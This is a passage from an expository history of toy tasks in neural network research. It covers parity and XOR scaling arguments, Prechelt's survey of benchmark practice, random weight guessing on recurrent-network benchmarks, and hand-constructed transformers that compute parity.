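The two studies also averaged their runs differently. Some runs never finished, so Tesauro and Janssens averaged the speeds of the runs and took the inverse. Under this method, one run of 100 presentations and one of 10,000 average to 198, where the ordinary average is 5,050. Fahlman used ordinary averages, with restarts included as before, and quickprop still needed only about an eleventh as many passes as backpropagation at eight inputs. But its passes still grew exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 with each added input, compared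 with 2.1 for backpropagation.

Tesauro and Janssens concluded that earlier hopes for backpropagation had been too optimistic. They advised using it, and probably every other known method for training networks on labeled examples, only for low-order tasks.

### The 1988 argument about scale

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, used such worries to criticize the whole revival of neural networks. He discussed a network that had needed 2,232 presentations to learn XOR, and asked whether to be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He preferred to ask which tasks such a network would learn quickly, which slowly, and why. The field had no theory to answer this. In his view its theories might rest on "quicksand", because all the demonstrations used toy-sized problems and nobody had given a reason to expect the same performance at realistic sizes. He also asserted that networks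 scale very badly.

Minsky and Papert gave the reasoning behind this in the epilogue they added to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, which Olazaran (1991) quotes at length in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. Backpropagation is a form of hill-climbing, which improves a solution by small steps. Minsky and Papert recalled that in the early years of cybernetics everyone knew that hill-climbing handled easy problems but nearly always became impractical on larger and more complex ones. They saw nothing in the new work to change that view. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had the opposite impression, since training had led to a solution in virtually every case they simulated.

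The two sides even disagreed about the same parity experiment. Rumelhart and his colleagues counted it as a success that their network, with four inputs and four hidden units, learned parity after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen cases, or 45,200 in all. Minsky and Papert replied that nobody could tell whether this was a good result without knowing why it took so long. Tesauro and Janssens's figures support Minsky and Papert's caution but not their pessimism. With twice as many hidden units and tuned settings, the same task took about 1,200 presentations on the more generous of Tesauro and Janssens's averages, so the original setup, rather than parity itself, probably accounted for much of the 45,200.

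Papert was right that the successes on toy tasks did not justify a forecast. But his own claim that networks scale badly was also a forecast, and it too drew on small, analysable cases. He said that he and Minsky had chosen perceptrons because they were simple enough for rigorous mathematics. Theorems about perceptrons could show what might go wrong in other networks, but not how often it would go wrong on practical tasks.

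Neural networks were already producing practical results. Olazaran describes NETtalk, a network with 203 input units that learned to pronounce English text. After 50,000 training cycles it reached 95% accuracy on its training words, and 78% on a further passage it had not trained on. Tesauro later developed a backgammon network, a version of which beat all seven other programs at the 1989 Computer Olympiad in London. Even so, Minsky told Olazaran that nobody knew whether the new networks could solve any difficult problem. For some time the pessimists seemed to be right. In his *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) recalls that neural network research died out again after the 1980s and came back two decades later as deep learning.

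### When similar cases have opposite answers

Changing any one input changes the parity, so the cases most similar to any given case all have the opposite answer. *Learning Internal Representations* had already pointed out this difficulty in XOR, where the inputs that overlap least need identical outputs. A learner that knows every line of the parity table except one, and copies the answer from the most similar line, will always get the missing line wrong, because all n lines that differ from it in one input have the opposite answer.

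In an exchange with Andy Clark and Chris Thornton in the 1990s, Robert Damper argued that parity is for this reason not a generalisation problem, and that failure on it is no evidence about learning in general. Clark and Thornton held that, like parity, real tasks often have regularities that appear only after the learner recodes the data, and that people and animals still master such tasks.

Damper was right that parity is a bad stand-in for tasks such as recognising handwriting, where changing one pixel almost never changes the digit. But a learner can generalise on parity if it is restricted to the right family of rules. Suppose the rule must be the parity of some unknown subset of three inputs, and the training examples are 110, which gives 1, 011, which gives 1, and 111, which gives 0. The last two examples differ only in the first input, so the first input must belong to the subset.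 Comparing 110 with 111 shows that the third belongs too. The second cannot belong, because 110 would then give 0. The rule is therefore the parity of the first and third inputs, which gives the answers for the other five cases.

The same method, solving linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, works quickly for hundreds of inputs but breaks down when some of the answers are wrong. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the running time of the best known method for noisy parity as 2<sup>O(d/log d)</sup> for d inputs, only slightly better than exponential. So failure on parity shows that a learner relies on similarity or on partial clues, but not how often those clues are missing elsewhere.

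### When only a few inputs matter

Recent work mostly uses sparse parity, in which only k of the n inputs affect the answer and the learner has to discover which ones. This allows the size of the input, n, to vary separately from the order of the rule, k. In ordinary parity the two are equal.

In sparse parity, a nearly correct guess at the relevant inputs does no better than a completely wrong one. If the answer is the parity of inputs 2, 5 and 9, then the parity of inputs 2, 5 and 7 matches it exactly half the time, as does the parity of three wrong inputs. Roughly k log n examples contain enough information to identify the k relevant inputs among n, but finding them is hard. For any method that works from noisy averages over the data, the number of averages needed grows as n<sup>k</sup>. Gradient descent with limited precision is one such method, whatever the network.

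Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary networks come surprisingly close to this limit. They tested 10, 20 and 30 inputs with two, three or four relevant ones, on fifteen network setups that included single neurons with wave-shaped responses. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs learned the task within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates, which is a lenient criterion for success. Transformers also learned the task, but less reliably with small batches of examples.

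In most setups the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues gave good evidence that the network was making progress during that time, rather than searching blindly until it got lucky. None of their million runs succeeded unusually early, as some would have under blind search. The time a run took depended mainly on its starting weights and hardly at all on which examples it drew. According to their mathematical analysis, the average gradient is slightly different for the relevant inputs from the start, and training gradually amplifies this difference long before the error improves.

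They also found that the number of steps grew as a power of n at first, but the exponent rose for larger n. A forecast based on the smallest networks would therefore have been too optimistic, although one based on the smallest XOR network would have been too pessimistic.

Researchers still use sparse parity as a test bed. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), for example, uses it with three relevant inputs out of forty to study networks that start to generalise long after training begins. There are only 9,880 possible sets of three inputs, so a computer could try them all.

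*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) also makes the limit more exact, by showing that a network can use more width to save training time. If it has k hidden units for every possible group of k − 1 inputs, the search over groups is built into its width, and a single sufficiently precise measurement of the average gradient reveals the whole subset. This takes 3,675 hidden units with three relevant inputs out of fifty, and about 1.5 million with three out of a thousand.

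A loss surface without bad local minima can still be hard to train on, as the long plateaus in XOR training suggested. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped network with an XOR at each branching point. For parity, its loss surface has no bad local minima of the relevant kind, so a downhill path always exists. But at one point where the network has half-learned the task, every downhill path has order at least n/2. Roughly, the more inputs there are, the flatter these paths are at the start, so a method that relies on the slope will hardly detect them.

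The limit has exceptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it applies to gradient descent on noisy averages, which needs exponentially many steps to learn full parity unless the noise is exponentially small. Ordinary training uses individual examples, which can carry more information. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that such training, with a specially constructed network and starting weights, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including the one that solves linear equations. No one would arrive at that network by accident, but it disproves the general claim that neural networks cannot learn parity.

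### Parity one step at a time

A person checking the parity of a long string would go along it bit by bit, keeping track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, rather than take it all in at once. Each step is an XOR of two bits. In 1969, Minsky and Papert contrasted perceptrons with step-by-step procedures of this kind and warned that doing everything in parallel could require vastly more computation.

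Transformers can work in steps if they write down intermediate results, a technique called chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example with four relevant bits out of eight. The network computes the parity of one pair, then the other, and combines the two results. This replaces one task of order four with three tasks of order two. During training, the researchers gradually replace the written results with blanks, so that the network has to do the intermediate work internally.

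In both theory and experiment, written intermediate steps greatly help transformers learn parity. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve parity when the training data include the correct intermediate steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning full parity with written steps and a much weaker one without them. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained with written steps solved parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits. When the researchers erased the steps, accuracy fell to between 49.3% and 50.9%, which is about chance.

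The same experiments included transformers that wrote out no steps but received dense supervision, which is training on more targets than the final answer alone. Of these, 15 out of 18 solved parity, so the written steps are not essential. The important factor seems to be training that rewards progress on parts of the problem, which is close to Clark and Thornton's point about recoding the data.

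### Why the limit held and the forecast failed

The 1969 theorem about computing parity with restricted units still holds, and later proofs show that parity is hard to learn from noisy averages. The forecast also assumed that practical tasks would become hard in the same way as they grew. A larger photograph has more pixels, but recognising what it shows does not require an exact relation among all of them. An edge or a patch of colour makes some answers more likely than others, and a network can improve a little by using it. In parity, by contrast, no group of fewer than n inputs gives any information about the answer.

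A newer set of theorems describes this difference precisely. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) summarises them. Suppose each input is −1 or 1, and compare two targets:

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

y = x₁x₂x₃

The first target is a staircase. The network can find x₁ alone, use it to find x₂, and then use both to find x₃, so the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, d. The second target is a sparse parity. The network has to find three inputs at once, a leap of three, and the number of examples needed grows as about d². With a thousand inputs, leaving constants aside, the staircase takes thousands of examples and the parity takes millions, although both targets involve the same three inputs and the same highest-order product.

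These results hold for particular kinds of data and training, and researchers have only conjectured the general version for ordinary gradient descent. Reusing the same examples can avoid the barrier. Still, the results provide much of what Papert asked for, a theory of which tasks a network learns quickly and which slowly. Tesauro and Janssens's advice to stick to low-order tasks also looks better than their pessimism, provided that "low-order" includes complicated tasks that a network can learn in small stages.

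Tesauro and Janssens chose parity partly because its symmetry and known order made it easy to reason about, but it is much harder to learn than most tasks of the same size. Unusually, the convenient choice made a pessimistic forecast, rather than an optimistic one, look better supported than it was.

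## What published papers tested on

Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist at the University of Karlsruhe, had often felt that even leading journals published new training methods with too little testing. To check this impression, he went through four journals and tallied what their papers tested on, reporting the results in *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (1996). His tally helps show how much ordinary research relied on toy tasks, which can't be judged from the fame of XOR and parity.

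### A count of 190 articles

Prechelt looked at 414 articles from 1993 and 1994 in *Neural Networks*, *Neural Computation*, *Neurocomputing* and *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*. He kept the 190 that proposed, compared or applied learning algorithms for practical problems. The excluded articles included 122 theoretical ones and 57 on models of biological networks. He also left out borderline articles, so that the field would not be faulted for work that was never meant to contain a full test.

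He sorted the test problems into three kinds:

- *Artificial* problems use data from a simple logical or arithmetic formula, such as parity or a sine wave.
- *Realistic* problems also use generated data, but the data come from a more lifelike model, such as the physics of a pole balanced on a moving cart, a chaotic process or random clouds of points.
- *Real* problems use observations of the physical world, which usually contain noise, errors and surprises.

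Prechelt's artificial problems are toy tasks in the usual sense. Both his artificial and his realistic problems use simulated data, generated by a rule that a researcher wrote.

| Finding | Share of the 190 articles |
|---|---|
| No experiments at all | 3% |
| No realistic or real problem | 29% |
| No real problem | 65% |
| More than one real problem | 8% |
| No comparison with a known algorithm | 33% |
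| Below Prechelt's minimum standard | 78% |

The minimum standard, which Prechelt called very modest, was two realistic or real problems and a comparison with one other algorithm. 33% of the articles failed because they made no comparison, and another 45% made one but used fewer than two realistic or real problems.

By this count, toy tasks were common but did not dominate. About 26% of the articles tested an algorithm only on artificial problems (the 29% in the table minus the 3% with no experiments). Simulated data did dominate, since about 62% of the articles reported experiments that included no real problems. No article used more than three real problems. *Some Notes on Neural Learning Algorithm Benchmarking* (Prechelt, 1995) reported similar figures from an earlier count of 113 articles, in which 34% used no problems other than toy ones and another 41% used only one other problem.

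Prechelt seems to have classified the articles alone, and nobody double-checked his classifications. He admitted that the data probably contained errors, but argued that even a large margin of error would not change his conclusions. That is reasonable for the 78%, but the 29% depends more on what counts as a toy problem, and a stricter reader might include random clouds of points. The counts can show that an evaluation was poor but not that it was good, because an article with six test problems may still have used irrelevant ones or described the experiments badly. Prechelt therefore drew no conclusions from high numbers.

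He excluded theoretical articles, so his survey provides little evidence about research that explains how networks work, which is the main target of the circularity argument. The articles he counted mostly made forecast claims, that a new algorithm would be useful in practice, and success on parity is weak evidence for such claims.

### Why authors might have chosen toy tasks

Prechelt counted the problems that papers used but did not record why authors chose them. The count would be the same whether an author picked parity because it was easy to analyse, because it trained quickly or because no better data were available.

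An earlier report, Prechelt's *Proben1* (1994), gave five explanations for limited testing, which he also called excuses. Training took a lot of computing time, other researchers' programs were often unavailable, real data were hard to get, preparing data took work, and published results were often impossible to compare. He did not list ease of analysis. Prechelt thought computers were already fast enough for small and medium-sized data sets, and that researchers could share the data and the work of preparing them. These were one informed observer's guesses, but they suggest that computing time and convenience may explain much of what looks like a preference for problems that researchers could analyse.

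Prechelt suspected that some researchers consciously matched their data to their algorithm to get better results. For example, a researcher might generate clouds of points from bell-shaped distributions and then classify them with a network built from bell-shaped units. The network will do very well because its units already have the right shape. If he was right, these researchers chose tasks for the results they would give, which is worse than choosing them for being easy to analyse.

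XOR had become popular because backpropagation could learn it, while no training method known in the 1960s could. Prechelt nevertheless considered XOR and parity poor benchmarks. Their rules are unusually regular, and a network can get every case right, which is rare with real data. An algorithm that favours such regularity could beat a competitor on these tasks but lose to it on practical ones.

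### Proben1 and the shared data sets that followed

Prechelt's remedy was Proben1, a free collection of 15 problems from 12 domains, including the diagnosis of cancer, diabetes and thyroid disease. All but one used real data. Most of the data came from the UCI archive at the University of California, Irvine, but researchers had been using different versions of it and dividing it up in different ways. Prechelt put the data into a form that networks could use directly and fixed which examples were for training, adjusting the settings and the final test. He also wrote rules for running and reporting experiments. One common mistake was to adjust the size of a network after looking at its test results, which invalidates them because nobody can do this in a real application.

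By 2011, shared data sets were routine in machine learning and had drawn criticism of their own. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the 148 with experiments, 39% used synthetic data, 37% used UCI data, and 23% used only data from one or both of these categories. At most 23% therefore relied on synthetic data alone, far below the 62% in Prechelt's survey, although Prechelt covered neural network journals and Wagstaff covered a general machine learning conference.

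Only one of the 148 papers interpreted its results in terms of the field that the data came from. Wagstaff argued that UCI data sets were in some ways less useful than synthetic data, because researchers had not controlled how the data arose and were no longer in contact with anyone who needed the answers. Many researchers had competed to classify irises or mushrooms most accurately, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. The mushroom problem is also the only one in Proben1 that does not use real data. Researchers can choose real data for convenience too, so replacing toy tasks with shared data sets does not remove the selection effect.

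### Solving benchmarks by guessing

Prechelt's survey also did not measure how hard the test problems were. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter found a simple way to do so for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and feeds its own activity back into itself, so it can remember earlier elements. Training such networks over long sequences was difficult, because the error signal tends to shrink to almost nothing or blow up as backpropagation carries it back through many steps. Researchers had proposed several sophisticated remedies and tested them on a few toy tasks:

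- In the latch problem, the network must remember one of two starting signals while noise follows.
- In the two-sequence problem, the first few elements determine the right answer, and the rest are noise.
- In the parity problem, the network reads a long string of bits and must give its parity.
- The Tomita grammars are small sets of rules for strings of two symbols. The first, for example, allows only strings made up entirely of 1s.

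Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996), in *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, used no training. They drew every weight at random between −100 and 100, and redrew them all until the network classified 100 sequences correctly. The networks that passed this test also classified all of 100 new sequences correctly. The sequences were 500 to 600 steps long, longer than in most earlier experiments.

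Schmidhuber and Hochreiter concluded that guessing beat the published methods on these tasks. Three years later, they published a more careful version with Yoshua Bengio, *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999), which added harder variants of two tasks. Bengio's earlier papers had introduced some of the benchmarks. The table combines the results, with a range where they tried more than one network.

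| Task | Published methods: trials or training sequences | Guessing: average trials |
|---|---|---|
| Latch | 1,600 | 6 |
| Two-sequence, one informative element | no figure | 718–1,247 |
| Two-sequence, three informative elements | 6,400 (6% errors) or 2,900 | 68,000 |
| Parity, clean inputs | 810,000 (no errors), 54,000 (5% errors) or 3,400 (12% errors) | 250–2,906 |
| Parity, noisy inputs | similar to clean inputs | 41,400 |
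| Tomita grammar 1 | 23,000–46,000 | 182–288 |
| Tomita grammar 2 | 77,000–200,000 | 1,511–17,953 |
| Tomita grammar 4 | 46,000–210,000 | 13,833–35,610 |

Guessing works on the latch problem because the network has only three adjustable numbers, and with values drawn from such a wide range, it is almost enough to get their signs right, which leaves only eight combinations. More generally, guessing works when a large share of all possible weight settings solves the task.

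Parity is hard for networks that take in the whole string at once, but much easier for a recurrent network, which works through the string bit by bit. Schmidhuber and colleagues warned that a task one kind of network can solve by guessing may still be a useful benchmark for another. They also noted that many standard networks without feedback can solve XOR in fewer than 100 guesses. Bland estimated a success rate of about one in 1,300 for the nine-weight network, so the layout matters for XOR too.

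The table also shows that the first paper overstated how well guessing works. It compared 718 guesses on the two-sequence problem with 6,400 presentations for an earlier method, but the earlier method's figure came from the harder version with three informative elements. On that version, guessing took about 68,000 trials, far more than the earlier method needed. Adding a little noise to the parity inputs also made guessing much slower than the best published method.

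Counting trials also makes guessing look better than it is in some comparisons. For the fourth Tomita grammar, the fastest published run used 46,000 training sequences of at most 10 symbols, or no more than 460,000 symbols. Guessing needed at least 13,833 networks, each of which had to read at least one sequence of 500 or more symbols, for a total of at least 6.9 million. Schmidhuber and Hochreiter made their own task harder by using long sequences, but ordinary gradient descent also gave reasonable results with very short ones.

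The latch and clean parity results undermined the evidence for several published methods. The methods could still learn these tasks, but researchers had presented that success as a sign that they could handle long sequences in general. A task that random weights solve in a few trials cannot support that prediction. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote in *Bridging Long Time Lags by Weight Guessing and "Long Short Term Memory"* that guessing was not a good algorithm. Its success cast doubt on either the quality of the other algorithms or the value of the chosen problems.

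### Harder toy tasks, and easy ones that stayed in use

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber were promoting a competing method, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It has memory cells that can hold a value over many steps, and gates that control when a cell takes in or releases information. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996), they called a task trivial if random search through the weights solves it quickly, then showed that LSTM could solve a task that was not trivial.

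Their main example, the adding problem, is another toy task. The network reads a long list of numbers, two of them marked, and must give the sum of the marked numbers at the end. Guessing fails because the network has to store exact values. LSTM learned the task after about 74,000 training sequences of around 100 steps, and after about 853,000 sequences of around 1,000 steps. It made at most three errors on 2,560 test sequences.

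The adding problem was a much better test than the latch problem, but the inventors of LSTM had again chosen a task that suited their method, since the memory cells are designed to hold exact values for a long time. The task showed that LSTM could do something its competitors could not, but only later work on real data could show that this ability was useful. LSTM later came into wide use in speech recognition and translation.

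Schmidhuber and colleagues recommended guessing as a routine first check on any new benchmark. Two decades later, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One standard benchmark was CartPole, where a controller must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Of 10,000 random networks with no hidden units, over 3% solved it, meaning that their average score over 20 attempts was a passing one. Researchers were still reporting record results on such tasks, often without realising how easy they were. Prechelt had named the cart and pole as an example of a realistic problem, so a realistic simulation can be as easy as an abstract puzzle.

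### What recent surveys count

A search found no survey like Prechelt's that counts toy tasks or model sizes in the interpretability and learning-theory papers of 2025 and 2026. Several recent surveys measure something close to this.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much interpretability research uses simplified tasks and small models, and that the findings may not carry over to realistic conditions, though they value such setups as controlled tests. They don't count how many papers use them. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable, meaning that the findings gave people too little to act on outside interpretability itself. That figure doesn't measure the use of toy tasks, because a study of a model of any size may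 or may not lead to a practical decision or a better design.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 papers on explaining or interpreting machine learning models, from three leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and its answers matched theirs in 88% of the 25 cases they checked by hand. They found that 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, while only 11% included a study with human users. None of the questions covered toy tasks or model size.

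*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models, comes closer to counting what researchers test on. Its builders used a language model to extract the findings from papers at the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR, one of the same three conferences. Most findings in the 2025 papers rested on a single model and a single data set. The builders included only claims about existing models and left out networks that researchers had trained for their own papers. This excludes almost every toy network, so the catalogue cannot show how common they are, but it does show that narrow testing is also common in research on full-sized models.

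The models chosen for a shared benchmark give a rough idea of the sizes that interpretability researchers work with. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, started with four models, ranging from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Llama with 8 billion. *MIB* warns that GPT-2 small, a heavily studied model, may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. The four models were chosen partly for their prominence in the field, so their range doesn't show how many papers use each size.

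Counting what current papers test on would not be hard. Moshkovitz and colleagues already have a procedure for checking hundreds of papers against a set of questions. Two more questions would cover most of what is missing: whether a paper tested anything besides toy tasks, and how large its largest model was.

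## Networks with hand-written weights: what could be computed against what is learned

Instead of training a network, a researcher can write its weights by hand, as Bland did with the NAND-and-OR network for XOR. Researchers do this for two main reasons. A handcrafted network can prove that networks of its kind are able to compute a task, which matters most when training fails. It also has a known mechanism, so developers of interpretability tools can check whether their tools find it.

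Parity in transformers is the best-studied example of the first use. A network without attention can compute parity with one hidden unit per input bit, but it handles strings of only one length. A transformer applies the same weights to strings of any length, so researchers wanted to know whether one set of weights could compute parity correctly at every length.

### Hahn's limit

Working transformers use soft attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from all positions. Theorists often study a simpler version, hard attention, in which each attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer) takes information only from the highest-scoring position. Hahn (2019) proved limits for both in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*.

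No transformer with hard attention computes parity for strings of every length. Hahn showed that one can fix a small share of the bits, say 1%, so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, and their number does not grow with the string's length. A long enough string therefore has an unfixed bit that does not affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the transformer gets one of the two strings wrong.

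The result for soft attention is weaker. A head's weights add up to 1, and in a string of n symbols no single position can receive more than a fixed multiple of 1/n. Changing one symbol therefore changes the final output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. But changing one symbol also flips the parity, so the outputs for odd and even strings must get closer as strings grow, and the network's confidence falls to chance.

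However, a network with low confidence can still classify every string correctly, for example by giving "odd" a probability of 0.5001 for every odd string and 0.4999 for every even one. Hahn could not rule out such a network, and noted that proving limits as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. He also pointed out that his results concern very long inputs. For any maximum length, one can build a transformer that is perfect up to that length.

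### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a transformer can recognise parity at every length by writing down the weights of one that does. It has two layers and keeps nine numbers at each position. An extra token at the start of the string collects the answer. For example, the string 10110 has three ones and, with the extra token, n = 6 positions, numbered 0 to 5.

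1. In the first layer, every position gives equal attention to all six positions. Averaging a marker that is 1 wherever the string has a 1 gives the fraction of ones, 3/6. Averaging a marker on the extra token gives 1/6, which the network needs later as a unit of measurement.
2. Each position i then compares its own number with the count of ones, k, by computing (1/n)[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)]. This equals 1/n when i = k and 0 everywhere else, so only position 3 now holds a value, 1/6.
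3. In the second layer, the extra token uses two heads. One gives more weight to odd-numbered positions and the other to even-numbered ones. The network subtracts the second result from the first, and the difference is positive if the marked position is odd.

The trick is to turn a question about a count into a question about a place. When n is even, the final output, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, is

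s = (−1)<sup>k+1</sup> · 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c sets how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. With c = 1 and six positions, s is about 0.042 for an odd count, which gives "odd" a probability of 0.511. With a thousand positions, the probability is 0.5000004. The formula for odd n is messier, but the sign still comes out right.

The difficulty starts in the first step, where attention takes averages and so can supply k/n but not k. The averages for neighbouring counts differ by only 1/n. With six positions, going from three ones to four raises the average from 0.5 to 0.67, but with a thousand positions, going from 500 to 501 raises it only from 0.500 to 0.501. The averaging in the second layer then reduces the signal by roughly another factor of n, so the final margin shrinks even faster than Hahn's limit requires.

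Chiang and Cholak ran their network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. It made no mistakes, and its confidence faded as predicted. They could restore its confidence with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers at each position to a fixed spread and so magnifies small differences. But this worked at every length only when they left out the small constant that implementations usually add to avoid dividing by zero.

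### Why training misses the solution

Chiang and Cholak next tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their handcrafted one, and the same position codes (numbers that mark each symbol's place in the input). None learned parity, either in this setup or in many others.

To see why, they returned to the handcrafted network and varied the one weight that produces k/n, whose correct value is 1. On either side of 1, the loss and accuracy swing up and down so rapidly that a small error in the weight would make the solution hard to recover. For example, if a string has 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the network behaves as if there were 501 ones, marks an odd position and gives the wrong answer. At 1.004 it behaves as if there were 502, and the answer is right again. A method that follows the local slope therefore gets no useful direction.

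Chiang and Cholak concluded that researchers had been treating three questions as one: whether a network can recognise a set of strings, whether it can do so with confidence, and whether it can learn to do so. Their first hand-written network was accurate but not confident. Adding idealised layer normalisation made it confident as well, but training still didn't produce such a network.

Chiang and Cholak's other toy task, FIRST, requires the network only to report whether the first symbol is 1. Transformers learned this easily, but those trained on strings of about 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000, because the attention on the first symbol became diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the string, fixed the problem. They then made the same change to an English-to-Vietnamese translation system. As they had predicted from the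 toy task, the change helped when the system was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. The gain was modest, with the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rising from 11.4 to 12.4. When the training and test sentences had similar lengths, the change made no significant difference.

### Better constructions, and the same failure to learn

Since 2022, theorists have removed much of what was artificial in the construction. Chiang and Cholak's position code, i/n, depends on the length of the string, so it has to be reset for every new length. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) presents a three-layer transformer that avoids this. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) presents a four-layer version that needs no layer normalisation and also works when each position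 can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models.

The same paper proves that no one-layer transformer computes parity. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits in a typical string that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity on strings of n bits, this is always n. For majority, which asks whether a string has more ones than zeros, it is only about √n, because a single flip matters only when the count is nearly tied. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can't grow much faster than √n. Computing parity therefore takes at least two layers, which is the number Chiang and Cholak's network uses.

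Sensitivity also helps explain why training fails. Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that a transformer fitting a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum of the loss surface. In their experiments, the surface for parity became steeper as strings got longer, while the surface for majority hardly changed.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that for almost every setting of a transformer's weights, once strings are long enough, some of them give the same output whichever single bit is flipped. Parity has no such strings, so the settings that compute it confidently at every length take up zero volume in the weight space, and random starting weights will almost surely miss them.

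This can't be the whole explanation for failures on short strings, because the theorem applies equally to FIRST, and Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. The steepness of the surface is a better candidate for explaining those failures, since it distinguishes parity from tasks that transformers learn.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports the starkest example of the failure. Its five four-layer transformers, each trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, got between 49.7% and 59.1% of those examples right. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, so the transformers had not even memorised the answers. This fits the earlier evidence that transformers can learn parity once training rewards partial progress. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified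 one-layer transformer and a hidden parity on a fixed number of inputs.

### How well possibility claims forecast learning

Altabaa and colleagues also tested how well seven theories of what transformers can compute predict what they learn. They worked out which tasks each theory predicts to be easy or hard, then compared those predictions with experiments on 19 task settings. Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy.

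One theory, TC⁰, treats a transformer as a shallow circuit of threshold units. It classes 17 of the 19 settings as easy, including parity, and small transformers learned 8 of those 17. It classes the other two as hard, and the transformers failed on both. The "easy" predictions were less accurate because a circuit or a handcrafted network establishes only that a solution exists, or that nothing yet rules one out, and training may never find it. Several other theories correctly class parity as hard but give the wrong reason, that transformers can't express it. Chiang and Cholak's network is a transformer that expresses parity.

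The theory that did best, C-RASP, is a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformer weights. In C-RASP, positions can share information only by counting. It matched 16 of the 19 results. It also matched 13 of 16 when predicting length generalisation, meaning success on strings longer than those in training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports a cleaner split on its own set of languages, with transformers reliably handling longer strings if C-RASP could express the language and consistently failing if it couldn't.

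But there are exceptions. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot express the look-up that an induction head performs, then trained small transformers that performed it on strings eight times longer than any in training. Conversely, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that C-RASP can express certain restricted versions of parity. Transformers should therefore generalise on them, but perhaps only after an astronomically large number of examples, which makes the prediction very hard to refute.

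None of the theories carried over well to large language models. Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained models on the same tasks, except those with hidden positions, without letting them write out their reasoning. The models failed on long majority problems and on looking up an item in a list by its number, both of which small transformers had learned. They succeeded at checking whether a graph contains a given connection, which small transformers had not learned. GPT-5 solved most of the settings when reasoning was switched on. Results from small transformers therefore wrongly predicted both successes and failures in large ones, even though the two share an architecture.

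### From a program to weights

Writing weights by hand is slow, and few people would do it for a long algorithm. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, 2021) introduced an alternative, the programming language RASP, from which C-RASP descends. RASP has two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as a transformer's feedforward layers do. A select-aggregate operation chooses, for each position, which positions to draw on and averages their values, roughly as an attention head does.

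A RASP program gives an estimate of how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task, and Weiss and her colleagues found that these estimates helped predict what trained transformers required. The programs were less reliable as descriptions of how the trained transformers worked. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the transformers' attention patterns resembled the programs to varying degrees and matched them only partly on string reversal.

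RASP programs were at first descriptions and not networks. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns them into the weights of a working transformer. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

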